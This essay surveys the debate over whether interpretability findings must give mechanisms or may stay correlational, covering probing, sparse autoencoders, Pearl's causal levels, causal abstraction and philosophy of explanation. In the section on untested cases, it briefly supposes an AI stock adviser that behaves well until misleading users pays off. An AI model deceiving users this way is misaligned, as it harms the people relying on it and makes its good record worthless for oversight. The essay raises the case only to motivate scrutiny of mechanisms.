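# Whether interpretability findings must establish mechanism or may remain correlational

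## Three kinds of claim about a feature

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in the arithmetic. It adjusts them repeatedly, in small steps, to improve some measured quantity, and a large language model has billions of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a resulting gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

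Interpretability researchers report different kinds of findings. Some report that a part of a network becomes active whenever a text mentions, say, dogs. Others switch the part off and report that the output changes. Researchers disagree about whether a correlation between a part and a topic can explain anything, or whether an explanation has to give the mechanism, meaning the parts, operations and organisation that together produce the behaviour. They also disagree about what it could mean to say that a part is *for* something in a system shaped by training rather than assembled piece by piece by an engineer.

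### Finding a feature and giving it a label

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. Early work often described networks neuron by neuron, but a single neuron may respond to several things with no evident connection. So researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and subspaces, which are spanned by several directions. A feature is any neuron, direction or subspace that researchers treat as a unit and try to describe.

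Researchers who know what property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that sorts texts by sentiment. A researcher runs sentences through it, records the activations of one layer, and, without changing the network, trains a second classifier to predict from those activations whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the activations carry information about parts of speech. The method goes back to about 2015, when researchers used it to see what grammatical information was in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words.

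A sparse autoencoder suits the case in which nobody knows in advance what to look for. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the original activations from that combination. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. In the standard version, training lowers the sum of two terms:

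‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the rebuilt list, and z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The squared term penalises differences between h and ĥ. The other term penalises the sum of the strengths in z, with λ setting the size of the penalty, so only a few entries are active on any one input. Neither term depends on what the rest of the network does with h.

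The output is a list of unnamed directions, often thousands of them, and researchers have also automated the naming. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes one method. For each feature, software collects some texts on which the feature is active and an equal number on which it is inactive, then asks a language model to describe the concept present in the first group and absent from the second. The model's answer becomes the provisional label. The software then draws fresh texts of both kinds, asks the model whether the label applies to each, and compares the answers with the feature's actual activity. Features whose labels score too low are excluded from the analysis.

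Other groups run the check slightly differently. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tests labels for features of crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers or several models with one dictionary. A judge model received a label, ten texts that activated the feature strongly and fifteen random ones, and had to pick out the activating texts. Mean sensitivity (the share of activating texts the judge recognised) and specificity (the share of other texts it rejected) were 88% or more. In an earlier method by Bills and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 looked at the texts that activated a neuron most and named what they had in common. The name was then judged by how well someone could use it to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023)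 gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 proposed "citations" for neuron 131 in the fifth layer, and the neuron did activate on a reference to the Testament of Moses.

These labels have known weaknesses even as descriptions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that labels drawn only from the strongest activations are not robust and that others have shown them to be easy to manipulate. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes MILAN, an early labelling system for image networks, and calls the system's descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

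### Activity, effect and purpose

Even if the label on the GPT-2 neuron is right, three claims about the neuron are easy to confuse. The first is that it is active when the text contains a citation. The second is that changing it changes what GPT-2 writes next. The third is that its function is to handle citations.

The labelling test addresses only the claim about activity. The test doesn't alter the network, so it can show only that the feature varies with some property of the input or output, which is a correlational finding. Supporting the claim about effects requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation, to see what changes downstream. The claim about purpose needs further evidence, because a thing can have effects that it is not there to produce, as when a refrigerator warms the kitchen.

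Some tools describe activity and effect separately. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing parts of language models automatically, uses one prompt to get a description of the text features that make a neuron activate strongly, and another to get a description of the kind of continuation the neuron contributes to. The second prompt lists possible next words, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how far the neuron promoted or suppressed it. The two descriptions can differ, as they would for a neuron that activates on opening brackets and promotes dates.

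Other papers use wording that claims more than their evidence supports. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-4o the samples that activate a neuron most strongly and calls its output an explanation of the neuron's "function". The MILAN paper uses the same word for a description that is also based on the inputs to which a neuron responds. The word there may mean only "what the neuron responds to", but a reader who takes it in its ordinary sense will see a claim about the neuron's purpose, when the evidence is only about its activity.

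### Seeing, doing and imagining

Observing that two things go together is different from knowing what would happen if one of them changed, and this distinction also applies outside neural networks. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the standard account of it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels.

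Association concerns the probability of y given that one has observed x, written P(y | x). For example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and anyone with the sales records can calculate how much more likely.

An interventional claim is about what happens when somebody changes something, such as what happens to a shop's sales if it doubles the price. The shop can't answer this from past records, because customers may react to the new price in ways the old data never captured, and earlier price rises may have happened under different conditions. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets x to a value, rather than observing x at that value.

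Counterfactuals involve imagining how a single case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if my headache went away after I took an aspirin, I can ask whether it would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl places the question "Why?" at this level.

Information from a higher level can answer questions at lower levels, but not the reverse. Pearl stresses that passive observation cannot reveal the effects of interventions, however much data one collects. Experiments do not settle counterfactuals in general either, because nobody can observe how patients who took a drug would have fared without it. This obstacle looks weaker for a network, because a researcher can rerun it on the same input with one activation changed. Even so, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who apply Pearl's levels to interpretability in *Position*, hold that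 claims about interventions no one has carried out remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

Two of the three claims about a feature match levels in Pearl's hierarchy. "Active when X is present" is an association, and "changing it changes Y" is an intervention. The third claim, "there to do Z", concerns why the feature exists or what it contributes to the whole, and accounts of function differ over which of these matters. It is therefore not simply equivalent to Pearl's counterfactual level.

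### A network with two hidden units

A very small network shows how far the claims can come apart. The input x is either 0 or 1. Two units, h1 and h2, each copy it. The output y copies h1, and no connection leads from h2 to anything:

h1 = x, h2 = x, y = h1

A probe trained to recover x from either h1 or h2 will be right every time. An automatic labeller would label both units "active when the input is 1", and both labels would pass every test on fresh inputs. Both units also match the output perfectly. Because h1 and h2 never differ while the network runs undisturbed, observation alone cannot show which of them the output depends on.

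An intervention shows it at once.

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for x | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with the output, network undisturbed | 100% | 100% |
| Output for x = 1 when the unit is set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Pearl's notation, P(y = 1 | h2 = 1) is 1, so anyone who sees h2 active can be sure that the output is 1. But if x is 0 or 1 with equal chance, P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 1)) and P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 0)) are both one half, so setting h2 makes no difference to the output. For h1, the corresponding probabilities under intervention are 1 and 0. The counterfactuals follow from the same equations. When the input and output were both 1, the output would have been 0 if h1 had been 0, but would still have been 1 if h2 had been 0.

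For real networks, Belinkov asks, "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" Researchers train the network for its own task and then train the probe on its frozen activations, so the probe's score provides no information about the original task. According to Barez and colleagues, a unit like h2 might arise when information is left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) divides probing methods into correlational ones, which examine whether a property is present, and causal ones, which examine how the model uses it.

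The deletion test can also miss a unit's contribution. If we change the last equation so that the output is 1 whenever *either* unit is 1, deleting h1 or h2 alone changes nothing, yet deleting both forces the output to 0. Each unit contributes to the output, but the other can compensate for its loss. In the original network, we can be certain that h2 is unused because we can see every connection. A researcher who deletes part of a large model and sees the same output has weaker evidence that the part was unused, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from unchanged behaviour that the model did not use the information.

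The equations also don't determine whether h2 has a purpose. Many people would say it had one if an engineer had added it as a spare, to be connected if h1 failed, even though deleting it changes no output. Most would say it had none if training had merely left it behind, although the two networks would be identical.

Researchers disagree on whether h2 is a feature. Joshi and colleagues use the word in a purely geometric sense, so any subspace counts as a feature, and establishing what it means takes further evidence. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. By their definition, h2 is not a feature, and calling something a feature is already a causal claim.

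### Why correlation seemed too little for an explanation

Philosophers of science distinguish explaining from describing, but they have disagreed about what makes the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which can describe a species' appearance with complete accuracy without explaining anything a biologist wants explained.

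Carl Hempel gave the most influential answer of the mid-twentieth century. On his deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"), we explain an event by deducing it from at least one law of nature and a statement of the circumstances. The deduction shows that, given the law, we should have expected the event. Two small examples did much to discredit the idea that such a deduction is enough to explain an event.

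If a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 45 degrees, the shadow must be 10 metres long, because light travels in straight lines. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. We can just as validly use the same law and angle to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height.

The other example comes from Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The generalisation has no exceptions and the logic is sound, but the pills are not the reason he does not get pregnant.

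Salmon's diagnosis was that neither deduction cites a cause. Hempel's laws are much stronger than the correlations a probe finds, so if a regularity without exceptions can fail to explain, a probe's accuracy can too. Probing also has a close parallel to the flagpole problem. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of the two, if either, causes the other.

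Salmon first tried to repair the account with statistics alone. He proposed that a factor explains an outcome only if it changes the probability of that outcome within the group concerned. This handles the case of John Jones, whose chance of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills. But it does not identify causes in general, because a chain in which A causes B and B causes C can produce the same pattern of probabilities as B causing both A and C. Salmon later abandoned the attempt and turned to tracing physical processes and their interactions.

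In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein describes how such troubles made room for the view that one explains a phenomenon by showing which organised parts and activities produce it. Older versions of that view took the pocket watch as their model and assumed that every part had a purpose. The philosophers now known as New Mechanists dropped this assumption, so on their account a researcher can describe a mechanism completely without making any claim about purpose.

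The flagpole and the pills are an argument that explanations should cite causes, but they don't establish that explanations must describe mechanisms. "My knee hit the desk and that tipped over the inkwell" cites a cause and explains the spill well enough for most listeners, even though it leaves out everything that happened between the knee and the ink. Some philosophers also defend non-causal explanations.

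### Four uses of "mechanistic"

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" does not reliably mark which papers make causal claims. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four uses of the phrase.

In its narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" describes work that identifies the causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output, at the level of its internal representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some components locate an earlier "A" and others attend to what came after it. This sense excludes tests that compare only inputs with outputs, and studies that only correlate activations with particular inputs, including most automatic labelling. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head would not meet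 this standard, because a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises that "ABABA" repeats and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting the next one.

In its broad technical use, "mechanistic interpretability" covers any research that describes a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how this use grew out of the narrow one. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are connected components that carry out a particular computation, from the saliency maps then common in image research, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. A 2021 definition compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program but did not specify which methods were acceptable. Since reverse engineering a network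 requires looking inside it, any research that looked inside a network came to count as mechanistic.

The other two uses of "mechanistic" are cultural. The narrow use refers to work from a community that formed around concerns about AI safety and for some years published mostly on blogs and forums, separately from the language researchers who were already probing networks. The broad use covers all interpretability research, partly because those language researchers adopted the label when the newer community attracted students and money.

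Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which probing is mechanistic only if causal tests accompany it. A paper reporting only that a probe can read x from h2 with perfect accuracy would therefore not count as mechanistic under their definition or the narrow technical one. It would count under the broad technical definition, and whether it counted under the narrow cultural one would depend on who wrote it.

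## The view that an explanation must give the mechanism

A definition of "mechanistic" can settle which papers belong to a field, but not whether the papers outside it explain anything. Some philosophers of science think that an explanation of a network's behaviour must identify the parts that produce that behaviour and show how they work together. In their view, a true statement about what a neuron responds to is one more fact that needs explaining. The view combines an account of what a cause is with an account of what a mechanism is.

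### Causes, parts and activities

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the best-known account of causes in terms of interventions. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* summarises his definition: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. This settles the flagpole problem, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't shorten the pole.

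The condition about the other variables also lets us identify a cause that has a backup. In the small network whose output is 1 whenever either h1 or h2 is 1, deleting h1 alone changes nothing if h2 is 1. But if we hold h2 at 0 and switch h1 from 0 to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, so h1 is a direct cause of the output.

Woodward's definition counts the knee hitting the desk as a cause of the spilt ink without requiring a description of any parts. That requirement comes from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, whose article "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000) describes mechanisms as organised entities and activities. Entities are components with properties such as location and structure. Activities are what the entities do to produce change. Entities and activities are organised so that together they lead from starting conditions to an end state.

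Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies this scheme to image classifiers. The process starts with an image and the network's trained parameters. Filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns, later layers combine the results, and the process ends when the last layer turns its scores into a probability for each class.

A general description that fits many image classifiers can't explain why one of them calls a particular photograph a dog. Millière and Buckner warn against treating such descriptions as explanations. In their view, knowing a language model's size, architecture and training objective is not enough to explain what it can do. Calling what the model does "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" is not enough either, because it only redescribes the behaviour.

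In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver turned the mechanist account into a requirement on scientific models, with neuroscience in mind. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. In the network where y copies h1 and h2 affects nothing, the model "y = h2" predicts every output, and h2 is a real part, but the dependency matches no causal relation. The model "y = x" also predicts every output and correctly represents x as affecting y, but it leaves out h1. Only a model in which x sets h1 and h1 sets y meets the requirement.

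### Four conditions on an explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions that an explanation of a network must meet to belong to mechanistic interpretability. It has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation explains the network but not the software around it. A language model produces probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A chatbot also contains a procedure for choosing among the candidates, and may contain search tools or a second model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that restricting explanations to the network limits what the field can explain, because people mostly deal with whole systems.

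An *ontic* explanation refers to real things. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation goes step by step, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps, and neither does the law "Metals expand when heated." An explanation of a rod's expansion must also say that heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. This requirement also rules out explaining something by a statistical association, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, or by a purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood."

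A *falsifiable* explanation yields testable predictions, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025).

The label "citations" for a neuron in GPT-2 meets three of these conditions. It is about the model, the neuron is a real part of the model, and testing the label on new texts could show that it is wrong. It fails only because it gives no causal chain. The claim "This neuron is there to handle citations" also fails, because it gives a purpose rather than a causal chain. Of the three kinds of claim about a feature, only a claim about effects can belong to a mechanistic explanation, and a single effect is only one link in the causal chain.

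The definition alone doesn't show that other descriptions fail to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they attach no value judgement to the word "mechanistic", and that other kinds of interpretability may well be useful in practice or as a step towards finding a mechanism.

They do, however, set the field a demanding goal, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, adding a and b first and then c always gives the same answer as adding b and c first and then a. If a network does one and a researcher describes the other, the explanation will predict every output correctly but be wrong about the mechanism.

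### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought to neural networks in 2021, is a way to find out which computation a network is performing. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm, changes matching parts of the algorithm and the network, and checks whether both respond in the same way.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and we suspect that it adds a and b first. The high-level algorithm is:

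S = a + b

output = S + c

The alignment then divides the network's internal variables into sets and matches each set to a variable in the algorithm. The inputs and the output are easy to match, so the substantive hypothesis is that a particular set of neurons, N, has the role of S. A translation function maps each pattern of activations in N to a value of S, and several patterns can map to the same value.

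Millière and Buckner state the condition for success. Take any intervention on the network that the translation function can turn into an intervention on the algorithm, and carry out both. If the results always agree after translation, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which puts activations from one input into a run on another:

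1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations in N. In the algorithm, S is now 9.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but replace the activations in N with the recorded ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. S is 9 and c is still 3, so the output must be 12.

If the network also outputs 12, it passes this trial. The result is informative because, without the intervention, the network would output 6 on the base input and 15 on the source input.

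But one success doesn't show that N carries a + b, because every number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so importing any two of them raises the total by 6. Using (4, 6, 9) as the source instead distinguishes the possibilities. The table is based on the assumption that the rest of the network adds whatever N leaves out.

| What N carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
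|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = trials on which network and algorithm agree / all trials

If the score is 100%, the algorithm abstracts the network exactly over the inputs concerned, and if it is lower, only approximately. If a, b and c each run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source inputs. Even a set of neurons with no effect would score 6.7% here, because the base and source sometimes have the same value of a + b. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong alignment would get.

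Causal abstraction makes Kaplan and Craver's requirement testable. Researchers align an explanation's variables with parts of the network, then use interventions to check whether the dependencies are causal. Millière and Buckner expect only approximate abstraction for large language models, but think it can still be faithful enough for a genuine explanation. The test's strength depends heavily on how complicated the translation function may be, since a test with no limit on that complexity has been proved too permissive.

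### Finding a mechanism in a trained network

Unlike with the sum, researchers studying an image classifier have no obvious guess about the algorithm to start from. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that such researchers should work as biologists do. Biologists break a capacity into smaller operations (decomposition), work out which parts perform them (localisation), and sometimes build a model from the result to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). Rabiza recommends the same procedure.

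Both papers use as their example Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. Simple edge filters fed into detectors of rough lines, then detectors of lines and early curves, and finally detectors of full curves.

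The curve detectors in InceptionV1 might have been responding only to a few familiar curved objects. To check, the researchers showed them artificial curves and found that changing the fill and colour made no difference. One of the researchers then set the weights of a network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred, and it responded much as the curve detectors did.

Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilt circuit a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. By itself, the test is somewhat less severe, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. A hand-built network that computes a + (b + c), for example, would match one that computes (a + b) + c on every input. The evidence that InceptionV1 actually uses the inferred algorithm comes mainly from the connections that the researchers traced in it. The rebuilt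 circuit strengthens the case by showing that this algorithm is enough to produce such responses.

Millière and Buckner argue partly from the difference between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they require three things of a representation: the activations carry information about a feature, the model uses that information in its task, and the model can misrepresent the feature. Ordinary probing supports only the first, and the other two need interventions.

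### The argument from untested cases

The main practical argument for requiring mechanisms concerns untested cases. Researchers establish a correlation in an unedited network on the inputs they have tried, and a large network has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Two networks can behave identically on every tested input and differ on the rest because they work differently inside. The correlation therefore doesn't establish what will happen on a new input or after someone edits the network. Knowledge of the mechanism fills this gap by showing which parts determine the output and what happens if they change. Proponents conclude that safety requires this knowledge, because a system in use will meet situations its developers did not test, and they may have to alter it when it goes wrong.

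Different mechanisms can fit the same data. Millière and Buckner describe an example from Nanda and colleagues, who studied small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Early in training, the networks had memorised the training examples and did badly on others. By the end, they represented each number as a rotation and combined the rotations, which works for examples they had never seen. Both methods give the right answers on the training examples.

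The network developed the rotation method gradually, while its scores on fresh examples were still low. Nanda and colleagues could follow this progress only with measures based on the mechanism. A test on fresh examples would also have distinguished a network at the end of training from one at the beginning, but it would have missed this earlier change.

Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and Kästner and Crook say this discovery made the behaviour easy to explain and predict. They ask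 what would happen if an airport weapons scanner had a similar weakness.

CLIP supports the view less strongly than they suggest. The finding that a neuron responds to both pictures and words describes only the neuron's activity. It explains the mistake only if CLIP uses these neurons to classify images, which is plausible but is exactly what a mechanist would want tested. If the finding was useful before anyone tested this, correlational findings can sometimes help to predict failures.

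Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a different reason for distrusting past performance. If an AI system recommends a stock, its record of good tips is some reason to follow the advice, but the record is a poor guide if the system may be deceptive, because a deceptive system could behave well until it had something to gain by misleading the user. They want the user to be able to rely on the reasons behind the recommendation.

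The argument doesn't give enough support for the step from known mechanisms to untested cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a particular range of inputs. If we have tested the adding network only on numbers up to 10, it may use other neurons for larger ones. Knowing the mechanism is still more useful than knowing a correlation, because we can check whether the network still relies on N for larger numbers, but we do have to check. Kästner and Crook themselves present mechanistic research as a complement to testing, and accept that it won't predict everything a system does once it is in use.

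Most of this work also requires access to the network's weights. Millière and Buckner point out that academics and regulators usually lack that access for leading commercial models. For those models, a safety standard that required a mechanism would make outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation.

The argument gives good reason to look for mechanisms before trusting a system where failure would have serious consequences. It doesn't establish that every explanation must give a mechanism, because someone could accept every step and still hold that a description without one answers other questions well.

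### Choosing between explanations that qualify

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two research groups published apparently valid mechanistic explanations of how the same model did the same algorithmic task, but the explanations contradicted each other. Because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions don't determine which explanation to prefer, they add a list of "explanatory virtues", properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

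Several of these are probabilities. If E is an explanation, x_T the data that researchers used to build it and x_I data they had not yet seen, then:

accuracy = P(x_T | E)

fruitfulness = P(x_I | E)

An explanation can be accurate just because someone adjusted it to fit the known data. Fruitfulness is harder to achieve because it depends on new data.

Another virtue, co-explanation, is the extent to which an explanation accounts for observations together, beyond what it says about each one separately:

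co-explanation = log [ P(x_T | E) / ∏ P(x_T,i | E) ]

For example, suppose that, under E, one switch controls two lamps and is on half the time. Then each lamp has a probability of ½ of being lit, and the probability that both are lit is also ½. If the lamps were independent, the probability that both are lit would be ¼. When we see both lit, the ratio of ½ to ¼ is 2, so co-explanation is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). Unification is the average of co-explanation over possible data.

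The list also includes precision (making predictions that rule a lot out), consistency, a high prior probability, an appeal to general laws, and simplicity. An explanation can be simple in having few entities, in being short to state, or in needing only a short program to generate it. Borrowing an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary. Where k is a measure of complexity, this means that no small edit to E would increase:

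log accuracy − k(E)

When choosing between explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws.

Most of these virtues don't favour mechanistic explanations, since a purely statistical model can also be accurate, fruitful and simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore keep the causal-mechanistic condition as a separate requirement that any explanation must meet, however well it predicts.

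Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue for believing the explanations that do well. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. But at least one of the two inconsistent explanations was wrong despite looking valid, which is a reason for caution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the wrong one would have failed a stricter test, and it might have, but then the strength of their argument depends on which tests an explanation has passed.

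### How much detail is enough

One objection to this view is that nobody could ever finish an explanation that must give every part and leave no gaps. Rabiza discusses a version based on Craver's own standard, by which a fully adequate explanation includes every causally relevant part and operation. A neural network is usually software that can run on many kinds of chip. If the chips are among the relevant parts, an account of the network alone is incomplete. Even without the chips, a complete account of GPT-3 would have to cover a model with 175 billion parameters.

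Mechanists can't defend their view by claiming that more detail always makes an explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone with a network's weights can write out every step of arithmetic from an input to an output. This formally proves that the network gives that output, but it isn't concise or illuminating enough to be a good explanation.

Defenders of this view hold that an explanation needs only the relevant detail, a position that Craver and Kaplan defended in general terms in 2020. Rabiza adds that every science stops at components it can treat as unproblematic. An account of a network can leave out the hardware unless the hardware affects the behaviour in question, as when a slow processor makes a self-driving car recognise an obstacle too late. Kästner and Crook point to the curve detectors, which involve more than 50,000 parameters but follow an algorithm that can be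 described in a few sentences.

Woodward's definition of a cause gives a test for which details an explanation needs. Suppose two patterns of activation in N both translate to S = 9. If replacing one with the other never changes the output, the difference between them is irrelevant to the sum, and the explanation can omit it. If the output changes from 12 to 13, the difference matters, and "S = 9" has left something out. The same test works for chips. Requiring a mechanism therefore doesn't mean requiring unlimited detail, provided researchers have settled which behaviour they are explaining.

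The case is less clear when an algorithm fits only approximately. An algorithm with 92% interchange accuracy gives the wrong result in 8% of trials, so it leaves out details that affect the network's output. Someone who has to guarantee the network's answers needs those details, but someone who only wants to nudge the answers in one direction may not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that how to measure precision also depends on the interpreter's aims. Two researchers with different aims could therefore agree about every part, intervention and result, and still disagree about whether they had explained the network.

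## The view that a description can explain without a mechanism

People who disagree about whether someone has explained a network may be asking different questions. Explaining how a network produces a particular output requires a mechanism, but explaining why so many different networks end up alike may not. Some philosophers argue that scientists often answer the second kind of question well without describing a system's parts. Some interpretability researchers defend description more modestly, saying that a young science has to find out what there is to explain before anyone can explain it.

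### Explanations that leave out the parts

Most of the philosophers' examples come from neuroscience. Simple cells, found in the primary visual cortex, respond strongly to a bar at one particular angle. If an experimenter lays a second bar across the first, the response drops. The original account of these cells, which considered only the signals arriving from the previous stage of the visual system, couldn't explain the drop. In 1992, David Heeger proposed that nearby cells also inhibit each cell, so that its response is:

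response = Eᵢ / (σ² + ΣE)

Here Eᵢ is the excitation of cell i, ΣE is the total excitation of cell i and its neighbours, and σ² is a constant that affects how soon the response levels off. Suppose σ² is 1, and the first bar excites our cell by 9 and its neighbours not at all. The response is 9/10, or 0.9. If the second bar then excites a neighbour by 9, our cell's response falls to 9/19, or about 0.47, although its own excitation hasn't changed.

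This computation, called normalisation, also occurs in the fruit fly's sense of smell, and many different circuits can carry it out. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whose argument Hochstein discusses, thinks these circuits all compute the same thing because it efficiently solves a problem they share. For example, normalisation can reduce the overlap between what neighbouring cells signal, so that the same number of cells carries more information. She calls this an efficient coding explanation, and thinks it works because it leaves out the details that differ between circuits. Tracing the wiring of one circuit, in her view, would not explain why they all compute the same thing.

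Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, makes a similar argument about how neurons fire. At the level of molecules, a neuron fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane, and recovers when potassium rushes out. A dynamical model, which describes how a system changes over time, can represent the same event with two variables:

V̇ = f(V, n)

ṅ = g(V, n)

V stands for whatever pushes the neuron towards firing, n for whatever brings it back to rest, and the dots mean rates of change. On a graph of n against V, each firing traces a loop. Neurons with different channels can trace loops of the same general shape, and Ross argues that a model can explain this shared behaviour without representing the channels. She draws on Robert Batterman's account of "minimal models" in physics, which leave out microscopic details that don't matter to the behaviour being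 explained.

Philippe Huneman's examples concern topology, the pattern of connections in a system. To illustrate the idea with an artificial network, suppose that every path from the input to the output passes through a single unit, which can only be 0 or 1. The network can then give at most two different outputs, whatever its other parts do. This bottleneck completely explains why the network never learned to sort photographs into three classes, and listing the weights would only obscure the explanation.

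### Why these explanations are not correlations

These cases do not support a defence of correlational findings, because both explanations predict what would happen if the system changed. The bottleneck's wiring allows at most two outputs, and a second binary unit alongside the first would raise the limit to four. We infer this limit from the wiring rather than from how many outputs such networks have usually had. Heeger's equation predicts the effect of exciting a neighbouring cell.

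Ross says explicitly that prediction isn't enough for explanation. Earlier defenders of dynamical models had relied on the models' predictive success, and she thinks this left them open to the mechanists' charge that such models describe without explaining. In later work, which Hochstein also discusses, she contrasts mechanisms with pathways, such as the sequence of steps from a gene to a visible trait. A pathway explanation traces what leads to what and deliberately omits how each step works, so it needs causal evidence but not a mechanism.

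The label "citations" for a neuron in GPT-2 gets no support from any of this, because it records only when the neuron is active.

Some mechanists reply that the philosophers' examples are abstract mechanistic explanations. They argue that V and n stand for real factors in a neuron, and that wiring is part of a mechanism's organisation. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the inference from "many circuits can do this" to "this is a different kind of explanation". But Ross points out that requiring a model to map onto a mechanism may demand very little. One version requires only that at least one variable correspond to a part and at least one dependency to a causal relation. If mechanists accept that version, they and their critics disagree about little more than whether to call these explanations "mechanistic".

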